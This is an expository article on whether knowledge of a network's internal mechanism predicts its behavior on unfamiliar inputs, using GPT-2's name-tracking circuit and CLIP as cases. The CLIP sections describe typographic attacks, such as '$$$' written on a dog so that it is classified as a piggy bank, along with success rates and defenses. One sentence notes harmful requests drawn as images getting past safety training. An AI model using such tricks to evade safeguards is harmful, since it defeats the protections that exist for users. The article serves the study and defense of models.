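# Predicting a neural network's behavior on new inputs from its internal mechanism

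## What it takes to predict a network from its mechanism

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated correction on examples. The network's builders choose the procedure and the examples, but they do not write the rule that the finished network follows, and they usually do not know what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe a trained network's mechanism by examining its weights and intermediate values. A mechanism is the internal computation that turns an input into an output, described at a level a person can follow.

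*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. The second half of that definition allows researchers to claim understanding because they can edit or steer a network, even if they can't predict how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. The first half is more demanding and raises two questions. Can researchers use knowledge of how a network computes its answers to predict what it will do on inputs unlike those already studied? And does that knowledge let them predict more than they could from the network's past behavior?

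### Networks, attention heads and circuits

Most of the networks researchers have studied this way are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer reads these lists and adds something to them, so the final list is the starting list plus everything the layers' components added. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this additive structure central to this work because it lets researchers ask how much each component contributed.

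The components that add to the list are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information from some positions in the text to others. At each position, it computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every position it can draw on. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, then adds in the information from those positions in those proportions. An MLP transforms the list at each position separately. At the end, the network converts the list at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

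A circuit is a small subset of these components that researchers propose performs a given task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The network's task was to finish a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". They measured success by the logit difference, the network's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "John". This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences.

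To find the circuit, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the network on a sentence and replaced what a single head sent directly to the output with what that head had sent on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered. They then used the same method to find which earlier heads fed into those heads, and continued back towards the input.

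Researchers still have to test the candidate components they find, usually by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see what depends on it. The simplest ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a baseline, so they substituted that average instead. A circuit is necessary for the task if ablating it ruins performance, and sufficient if it still performs the task when everything outside it is ablated. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behavior when run alone in this way.

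Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method shift faithfulness scores a good deal, and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces internal values with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits that did well under average-value ablation but fell short under causal scrubbing. Researchers also usually run these tests on the same kind of input that they used to find the circuit, so even a high score doesn't show how well the circuit explains behavior on other kinds of input.

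### Two bracket checkers

A small example shows why "elsewhere" is a problem. Suppose a network must accept or reject strings of brackets. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules it might learn. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

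| String | o(j) − c(j) at each position | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `())` | 1, 0, −1 | reject | reject |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accept | reject |

If every training string resembles the first two rows, satisfying both rules or neither, a network can reach a perfect score by following either rule. But the rules disagree on many other strings. The counting rule accepts all 184,756 arrangements of ten opening and ten closing brackets, while the nesting rule accepts only 16,796 of them, or one in eleven.

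Strings like those in the training set are in-distribution, and strings such as `))((` are out-of-distribution. In-distribution testing can't distinguish the two checkers, because they give the same answer on every in-distribution string. With brackets, it is easy to think of `))((` and run the network on it, but with a large language model nobody knows in advance which inputs would reveal such a difference, and there are far too many to try.

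Looking inside the network might help show which kind of checker it is. A counting checker needs only two totals, which do not depend on the order of the symbols. A nesting checker must somehow register whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, reading from left to right. If a researcher found a component that responded at exactly the positions where they do, and showed that the network's answer depended on it, the researcher would have reason to expect the network to reject `))((` before running it on that string.

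But inspection can run into the same ambiguity. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a network that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must become masculine or feminine. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron (a single unit inside the network) that produces the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the network biased, or men, which would not. Either way, it is active on the same training sentences, so the researcher could tell which it detects only by testing a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that explanations can fit the observed data equally well and still diverge arbitrarily on data nobody has examined.

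### Three routes to a prediction

There are at least three ways to arrive at a prediction about `))((`, and they rest on different grounds.

One way to make a prediction is to derive it from the mechanism. For example, a researcher finds that the network compares two totals and concludes that it must accept any string in which the totals match. This reasoning applies even to strings that look nothing like the ones studied, provided that the network still uses the same computation to process them.

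Another is behavioral extrapolation, predicting what a network will do on new inputs from its past inputs and outputs, without looking inside. Someone tries three or four badly nested strings, sees the network accept them, and expects it to accept the rest. This takes little effort and is often sensible. It becomes less reliable as the new inputs differ more from the old ones, and it is hard to tell in advance where it will fail.

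The remaining route uses an internal signal whose role nobody understands. A researcher might notice that networks with a certain attention pattern usually follow the nesting rule, and use the pattern as a predictor without knowing what it does. Li and colleagues defend this practice by comparing it to genetics, where red hair helps predict a person's response to painkillers even though nobody thinks the hair causes it. In their own trained bracket classifiers, some of the attention patterns that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. Such a signal can be an excellent predictor, but using it is not predicting from a mechanism, and its success should not count as evidence that anyone has understood the network.

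The timing of a prediction also matters. A forecast is a prediction about an input made before anyone runs the network on it. A run-time flag is a warning that a monitor computes from the network's internal state while the network processes the input. A flag may be very useful in a deployed system, where it can stop a bad answer from reaching a user, but developers cannot use it to learn beforehand which inputs to worry about. It also requires much less understanding, since the network has already done most of the computation for its response when the monitor reads its internal state.

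Ablation experiments test predictions about how an altered network will behave on familiar inputs, such as "if I disable this head, the score will fall". Predicting how the unaltered network will respond to an unfamiliar input, such as `))((`, is a different task. Li and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers often do the first and rarely the second. In their bracket classifiers, the effect of an ablation on familiar strings was a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Success at predicting the effects of interventions is therefore weaker evidence than it might appear that one can predict behavior on new inputs.

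### Prediction and explanation after the fact

An explanation may fit everything a network has been seen to do, which raises the question of why it should also have to predict new behavior. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether prediction supports a theory more than fitting it to evidence already in hand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls "accommodation". William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes took a more careful position, arguing that the date on which someone proposes a hypothesis adds nothing to its support, and that predictions seem special only because the people who make them usually already had some independent reason for the hypothesis.

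A thought experiment by Patrick Maher illustrates the opposing view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads for the next toss. A second person writes down all 100 results before the first toss, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss more. The results are the same in both cases, but the second person's correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is one in 2 to the power of 99.

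Other defenses point to the risks of accommodation, which is fitting a theory to data already known. Peter Lipton argued that a scientist who already knows the answer may fudge the theory to reach it without noticing. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued that a theory built to match all the data may also match the noise, and so predict new data less well. On these views, successful prediction matters only because it is a sign that a theory lacks these faults. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus describe considerable disagreement about the value of novel predictions, but few people oppose this modest claim, and the study of networks requires nothing stronger.

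Networks have so many parts that a researcher can easily find a plausible explanation by chance. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them were related to some property of the text, and a researcher tested each one separately at the conventional 5% threshold, about seven would appear related by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this problem with BERT, a well-known language model, using random weights so that the model had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many internal values still correlated "significantly" with whether the review was favorable. Those correlations are no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the paper also cites plausible-looking results on random networks from nearly every major method in the field, including circuit discovery.

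An explanation made after the fact can still have value. Deborah Mayo's standard is whether a hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false, and some hypotheses built from the data easily meet it. For example, the average of a class's exam scores is calculated entirely from those scores, yet it is certainly correct. A complete account of a very small network might be secure in the same way, but an account of a few dozen attention heads in a large one is not.

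### Five questions for judging a case

To judge a reported success, a reader first needs to know whether the researchers made the prediction before they saw the behavior. A dated document is the best evidence that they did, though not the only kind. Philosophers distinguish facts that nobody knew when a theory was built from facts that were known but that the theorist did not use. A failure the researchers already knew about can still support a mechanism if they did not use it to find the mechanism, but it may have guided them without their realizing it.

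New inputs can differ to varying degrees from the network's training data and from the inputs used to find the mechanism. A sentence may be ordinary for a model trained on web text yet far from the few templates on which someone found a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures the second kind of difference. It takes a circuit found on one variant of a task and subtracts its faithfulness on another variant from its faithfulness on the original. The result shows how well the circuit still stands in for the network, but not whether anyone could have predicted the network's answers. Adversarial inputs, which are built to make a network fail, are an extreme case, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which circuits carried over to them poorly.

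A third question is whether a control ruled out simpler explanations. If a researcher predicts from a mechanism that a certain phrase will confuse a model, they should also test phrases of the same length and oddity that the prediction doesn't cover, because any strange phrase might confuse the model. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's persistent weaknesses, so missing controls are common and worth noticing.

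The size of the effect matters as well as its direction, because a guess between two directions is right half the time. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's model Gemma misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two names in the code, "max" and "min", were misleading. With neutral names, it made the error once in 30 attempts. A prediction that renaming would reduce the error would have been equally correct if the count had fallen only from 26 to 22, but the names would then have been a minor cause.

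The last question is whether observing behavior alone would have found the same thing. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by giving AI agents the transcript of a model's response and a proposed edit to the prompt, then asking how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that describe what the model's internal state contains. The researchers scored the agents by accuracy and by AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that an agent ranks a random true claim above a random false one. In work on a model's mistakes, AUC-ROC is the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one. In both cases, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the tools improved on the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied or with predictors from any of three developers.

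This result seriously challenges the assumption that access to a network's internals must help, but it bears less directly on mechanisms in the strict sense. The tools mostly listed which concepts were present and seldom described how one led to another. For edits that did change the behavior, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. An agent given such a list still has to guess at the computation, much as it would from the transcript.

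## Written labels that fool the image model CLIP

OpenAI announced the image model CLIP in January 2021. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to a kind of object and to writing associated with that object. They suspected that a misleading label could therefore make CLIP mistake one object for another, and in many cases it did. It is not easy to tell how much this successful prediction depended on studying the neurons, because the team also credits one of CLIP's developers with first noticing that the model was learning to read.

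### How CLIP matches images to text

CLIP has two halves, one for images and one for text, and each converts its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the halves together on images from the internet and the text that went with them. Training adjusted the weights so that an image would score highly with its own text and poorly with text from other images. Goh and colleagues approximate the score as

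score = xᵀWt / (|x| |t|)

Here x is the list of neuron values near the end of the image half, t is the list that the text half produces, and W is a fixed grid of weights. Dividing by the lengths of x and t stops a list from scoring highly just because its numbers are large.

For a given text, Wt has one weight for each image neuron, so the numerator is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. If a neuron has a large positive weight for the text "a piggy bank", its activity will tend to raise that text's score, whatever in the picture activated the neuron.

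To classify a photograph, a user writes a description of each possible class and picks the one that CLIP scores highest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no further training on those classes. They can also use only the image half of CLIP and fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each image neuron a fixed weight for each class. Goh and colleagues fitted one to ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, using an average of only three neurons per class. Its top five guesses included the right class 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A few neurons evidently carry much of the information needed to recognize a class.

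### From piggy banks to dollar signs

The team studied what each neuron responds to by looking at the photographs that activated it most, artificial images optimized to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as pictures. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%.

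Many of the interpretable neurons were what the team calls multimodal. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings and photographs of Spider-Man, and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. In its announcement of the findings, OpenAI describes another of CLIP's multimodal neurons, number 1330, as a finance neuron. It responds to piggy banks and to the string `$$$`.

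CLIP's finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and its activity counts as evidence for the class "piggy bank". Writing dollar signs on a picture of something else should therefore add evidence for "piggy bank", perhaps enough to outweigh the evidence for the correct class. OpenAI reports that CLIP classified a picture of a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were written on it.

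Goh and colleagues first tried the idea by putting wrong handwritten labels on household objects. To measure how often it worked, they then took 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs and overlaid a text on each, always in the same font and at the same eight arbitrarily chosen places. An attack succeeded if the target class became the model's top choice, and they did not count photographs that the model had already put in that class. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of photographs correctly. These are the results for linear probes:

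| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the team found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% | Reading neurons |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | Searching class names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% | Reading neurons |
| Piggy bank | `$$$` | 6.99% | 36.4% | Reading neurons |

These are large effects. With 1,000 classes, a photograph that merely confused the model would very rarely be classified as "piggy bank" by chance, so the direction of the error is good evidence that the meaning of the text mattered, even without a control that used meaningless text. The researchers predicted which way the classification would change, but they had to measure the size of the effect. They had no evidence from the neurons that "trash" would succeed more than twice as often as `$$$`.

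The photographs were out-of-distribution mainly relative to the images the team had used to interpret the neurons. CLIP had probably seen many pictures with writing in them, since these are common on the internet, though pictures of dogs covered in dollar signs are much rarer.

### How much credit the neurons deserve

In the main text of their article, Goh and colleagues present the attacks as an idea that came from the neurons, which reacted so strongly to text that the team wondered whether handwriting alone could fool the model. Their note on who did what gives a slightly different history. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, "first observed that CLIP was learning to read", and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then ran the tests that confirmed the attacks worked. The team does not explain whether it discovered CLIP's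 use of text from the neurons, the model's outputs or both.

Researchers could have suspected that text would mislead CLIP without examining its neurons. CLIP was trained to match pictures to text, and the writing in a picture is often an excellent clue to its caption. Anyone who showed the model a few pictures of words could have seen from its classifications that it used the writing. Extrapolating from that behavior would have been enough to suggest trying a wrong label.

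There is a better case that studying the neurons helped the team choose some of the particular texts, such as `$$$` for "piggy bank" and "meow" for "Siamese cat". A search through class names would not have found these, because it can only return class names. The team did use such a search to find "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library", checking the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks. This brute-force method needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and some of the results were dramatic. When the team put the word "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua, the model's probability was 83.7% for "pizza" and only 1.5% for "Chihuahua".

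Even here, a person might have come up with the texts without looking at the neurons. Someone who knew that CLIP could read might well have thought of "trash" for a waste container and "meow" for a cat. Dollar signs are a less obvious choice for a piggy bank, since "savings" or "coins" would come to mind first, so they are the best candidate for something the researchers learned from the neuron. They were also the least successful text in the table. A proper comparison would have tested the researchers' texts against texts suggested for the same targets by people who had not seen the neurons. Goh and colleagues report no such comparison. They also don't say how many texts they took from neurons and found not to work, so their success rates measure how well the chosen texts worked on new photographs, not how often texts taken from neurons worked.

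Researchers could also have looked beyond class names without examining the model's internals, by drawing thousands of words and symbols onto photographs and recording which ones raised the probability of "piggy bank". They would have found `$$$` this way if it had been on their list. Knowing about the finance neuron shortened the search. The neuron also responds to "price" and "cheap", so researchers who examine it can find a family of related texts to try, and the same texts may affect any other class that depends on the neuron.

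The catalog of neurons is also incomplete. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighborhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of other neurons that explained this ability. A neuron can therefore suggest a possible failure, but researchers can't rule out a failure just because they haven't found a neuron for it.

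### Earlier attacks built from neurons

Researchers had already used internal features to design misleading images. *Activation Atlas*, a 2019 article by Shan Carter and colleagues, included attacks that add a patch of one image to another. Three of its five authors later worked on the CLIP study. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) made similar attacks from written descriptions of neurons. Their main network was a ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained to recognize scenes such as corridors and swimming holes.

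They described each neuron by a logical formula such as "(water or river) and not blue". They chose the formula whose matching image regions best overlapped the regions that activated the neuron, scoring each formula by the area of overlap divided by the combined area of both. A perfect description would score 1. With up to ten concepts per formula, the average score was only 0.099, so even the best descriptions left out much of what the neurons responded to.

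Still, some of the descriptions led to attacks that worked. A neuron for water that is not blue contributed heavily to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas colored the water blue, the network switched to "grotto", and so did several other networks they tried. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's classification to "clean room", but this did not work on the other networks.

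Mu and Andreas conclude that the swimming-hole error probably reflects a bias in the training data that all the networks shared, while the igloo error is specific to one network. The igloo error is more useful for judging the value of looking inside a network, because a study of the data, or of any one network's mistakes, could reveal a shared bias. The description of a single neuron pointed to the igloo error in the one network that made it. The other networks also served as a rough control, because they should have made the same mistake if any strange object in a corridor suggested a clean room.

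This evidence comes from a few hand-picked images, however. When Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo attack was fairly reliable, but one meant to get a street classified as a fire escape was less so. They also warn that descriptions of single neurons cannot establish a definite causal chain from input to decision.

### Whether newer models still fail

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the weakness on a much larger scale in *SCAM*. They collected 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a second version of each photograph with the writing covered up. Models had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. This test is easier to fail than the 2021 one because the word on the note is always one of the two options.

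They ran it on 99 models of CLIP's type and on vision-language models, which join an image encoder like CLIP's to a language model so that users can ask questions about pictures. Some of their results are below.

| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x4 (the version Goh and colleagues mainly studied) | 98.2% | 32.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (the image encoder in LLaVA) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
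| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues studied chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Across all 99 models of this type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the writing was visible. Model size made no clear difference, but training data did. The accuracy of one medium-sized design ranged from 40% to 92%, depending on who had trained it and on what data. For a few weakly trained models, the writing did not reduce accuracy. These models were also worse at recognizing the objects without the writing, and they may never have learned to recognize written words, in which case they lacked the mechanism the attack exploits.

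Vision-language models do better, and the strongest ones Westerhoff and colleagues tested made few mistakes. The scores for GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) are only a rough guide to the models that have since replaced them. Text in a picture can also act as an instruction to the model. *QuISE* (2026) lists studies of this, including one in which harmful requests got past safety training when they were drawn as images.

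Both LLaVA models in the table use the same image encoder, which is easy to fool on its own, but the model with the larger language model made far fewer mistakes. Someone who predicted the behavior of each whole system from the encoder's text-reading neurons would have been roughly right about the smaller model and badly wrong about the larger one.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested a prediction of this kind. They trained a version of LLaVA with a more robust encoder, which lost only 25 points on the sticky-note test, where the usual encoder lost 65. If LLaVA's weakness came directly from its encoder, the new version should have resisted the notes better. It scored 45.5% with the writing visible, against 54.7% for the original, and it also did worse with the writing covered. The encoder's behavior by itself was therefore not enough to predict the system's behavior. However, they used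 one small language model and did not tune the training, so a more careful attempt might succeed.

### Switching off the parts that read

If researchers have correctly identified the parts of CLIP that carry information about written text, they should be able to disable those parts and leave the rest of its vision intact. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) did this for versions of CLIP whose image half is a transformer. These versions cut the image into square patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, plus a summary list that gathers information about the whole image. CLIP computes its score from the summary list.

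They first measured how easily a simple classifier could recover the written word from the summary at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually through the network, while information about the text appeared abruptly in the second half. To find the attention heads that brought the text information into the summary, they calculated the share of each head's attention from the summary to the image patches that went to patches containing text. Most heads did not favor text, but a few favored it strongly. The researchers ranked the heads by this share and worked down from the top, disabling each head whose removal improved accuracy on mislabeled images. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images would have dropped by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, they disabled 8 of the 144 heads.

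Disabling those heads raised accuracy on photographs with printed labels by 17 to 22 points across five sizes of CLIP. Hufe and colleagues had used only printed text to find the heads, but accuracy also rose by 12 to 17 points on 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes, so the heads probably did not depend on a particular font or layout. The researchers also expected the altered models to become worse at reading, and their scores on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 points.

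These results support the proposed mechanism, although they mostly concern the altered networks rather than the originals. One of the heads could also be used to flag mislabeled images at run time. In the smallest model, the top-ranked head's attention to the image patches separated mislabeled images from ordinary ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.887. A classifier trained for the same purpose scored 1.0, but it had learned to detect the artificial labels in particular and missed much of the natural writing in ordinary photographs. The head also responded to natural writing, including watermarks and copyright tags.

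However, a method that uses no knowledge of CLIP's internals worked better as a defense. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues ran ordinary text-detection software on each image and blurred any writing it found. On photographs with printed labels, this beat their own method of disabling heads by 2 to 11 points for all five sizes of CLIP. Blurring has to run on every image, while disabling the heads is a single change to the model that requires no further work. But blurring relies only on the fact that writing misleads CLIP, which anyone can learn from its outputs.

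Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found a better way to pick out the heads. Their method considers what information a head takes from the text as well as how strongly it attends to the text. When both methods used the same small sample of images, theirs beat *Dyslexify* by about 6 points on average over four sets of mislabeled photographs.

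Liu and colleagues then applied the method to the image encoders of recent vision-language models, where the gains nearly disappeared. Accuracy on questions about mislabeled images rose by 1 to 2 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3, and by less than a quarter of a point for InternVL3.5. Hufe and colleagues had expected some difficulty because their method protects only the summary list, while many vision-language models also use the lists for individual patches. But Liu and colleagues disabled the heads' output for every patch, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The text may still reach the language model through other parts of the encoder. The method may also have chosen the wrong heads, since these encoders often have no summary list and Liu and colleagues had to use the first patch instead.

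## The name-tracking circuit in GPT-2 and the failures it predicted

The CLIP researchers knew what some neurons responded to, but not the steps by which the model reached its answers. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small that carries out those steps for one task, completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used the circuit to design sentences on which the network should do worse. Other researchers have since run the circuit on similar sentences and compared it with GPT-2's ordinary mistakes.

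### How the circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues propose that 26 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads together carry out a three-step rule:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads get the same information less directly. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "and", so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "and". Both routes leave a signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before.

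The remaining steps happen at the last word, "to", where the network predicts the next word. There, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal. They use it to change the queries of the three name-mover heads, which copy whichever name they attend to into the output. This shifts the name movers' attention away from John, so they mostly attend to Mary and copy her name.

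Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads transmit two things, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate them, they took these heads' outputs from other sentences, in which they had changed the names or their order, and inserted them into the original run. The result was close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the identity signal is the original one, 0 if it is for an unrelated name and −1 if it is for the other name in the sentence. Reversing both signals (P = T = −1) moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit. This is good evidence that the heads work as described, at least on sentences of this kind.

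Two other groups of heads do not fit the three steps. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers become important only when the researchers remove the regular ones. Ablating every MLP after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the network also needs those MLPs for the task, but nobody has explained what they contribute.

### Repeating both names

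Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away makes both names appear twice. Step 2 of the rule then discards both, leaving step 3 with no name to output.

The behavior of the heads suggests a milder outcome. The heads that detect repetition should respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The S-inhibition heads should then steer the name movers away from both names, so the preference for "Mary" should shrink. If the two names were inhibited equally and nothing else distinguished them, the network would pick the wrong one about half the time.

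Wang and colleagues tested this with five short sentences such as "Mary had a good day." As a control, they inserted the same sentences about John.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | "John" preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The names stand for whichever pair a given sentence used. The control is good because it rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would distract the network. The effect is also large, with errors about 33 times as common. These inputs were out-of-distribution only relative to the circuit's templates, since stories that mention two people twice each are ordinary English.

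The predicted direction was therefore right, but the network did far better than the rule. Taken literally, the rule gives no answer here, yet the network still preferred the correct name in more than three-quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully understand what happened in these sentences. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which could not happen in the sentences the researchers had analyzed.

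They also concede that the examples are simple enough that someone could, with enough effort, have found them without the circuit. A person who had only watched GPT-2 complete such sentences might guess that it favors whichever name has appeared less often. That guess also implies that the network would have trouble when each name appears twice, and it fits the control, where "John" appeared three times and the network did slightly better than usual. The test therefore supports this cruder guess as much as it supports the circuit.

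### How ablation gave the circuit the answer

Wang and colleagues ran only the full network on the new sentences. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit, using prompts generated from their own templates. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention the indirect object, Mary, twice, by adding "Mary was happy". Their "TripleIO" prompts mention her three times, by also adding "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full network's, so a perfect match would score 1.

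| Measure | Base | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The network's preference for "Mary" weakened each time her name was added, but the circuit's preference dropped a little and then recovered. The circuit's preference was more than two and a half times as strong as the network's on the TripleIO prompts. The circuit was supposed to implement a rule that fails on these prompts, but it did better on them than the network did.

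The cause was the ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the position of the second "John", because the sentences used to find it never contained a second "Mary". On a DoubleIO prompt, the same heads also operate at the second "Mary", but the ablation removes their output there. Only the signal that John's name has been repeated reaches the S-inhibition heads, so they can only steer the name movers away from John, which is always correct. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the subject's second appearance.

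They confirmed it by comparing individual heads in the circuit and in the full network. In the full network, S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attended more than twice as much to "John". One duplicate-token head and two induction heads showed the same change.

The comparison also helps explain why GPT-2 does better than the three-step rule. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favored the second "John" even in the full network, which the rule gave no reason to expect. The two names are therefore not inhibited equally, and GPT-2 usually still predicts "Mary".

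Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing connections from Mary's repeated name to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This added 10 connections to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The logit differences fell to 1.621 and 0.974, giving faithfulness scores of 0.765 and 0.778. The researchers needed no new heads and conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well.

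That conclusion is fair for the components, since GPT-2 does seem to handle all three kinds of prompt with the same 26 heads. It is less encouraging for prediction, because the researchers worked out which connections to restore by studying the network on the new prompts. Anyone using the original circuit to forecast the TripleIO results would have expected almost no change, but the network lost about 65% of its preference for "Mary". The verbal rule would have led them to expect that the network had no basis for choosing "Mary". The network's behavior falls between these opposite forecasts, even though both come from descriptions of the same mechanism. The guess that GPT-2 favors the less frequent name also fails here, since "Mary" appears more often than "John" in these prompts and the network still prefers it on average.

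### Differences in wording and name order

On ordinary sentences, the average logit difference was nearly the same in both studies, at 3.55 and 3.484. When "Mary" appeared twice, it fell by 65% on Wang and colleagues' sentences but by only 39% on those of Nainani and colleagues. Some difference in wording or sampling must matter a good deal, and neither the rule nor the circuit shows what it is. Nainani and colleagues also state that GPT-2 preferred the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. Converting the average logit difference into a probability gives the same figure, so it is probably not a share of prompts like the 23.4% in the earlier study.

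The network also did better on DoubleIO prompts when "Mary" came before "John" in the opening clause. Nainani and colleagues traced this partly to previous-token head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

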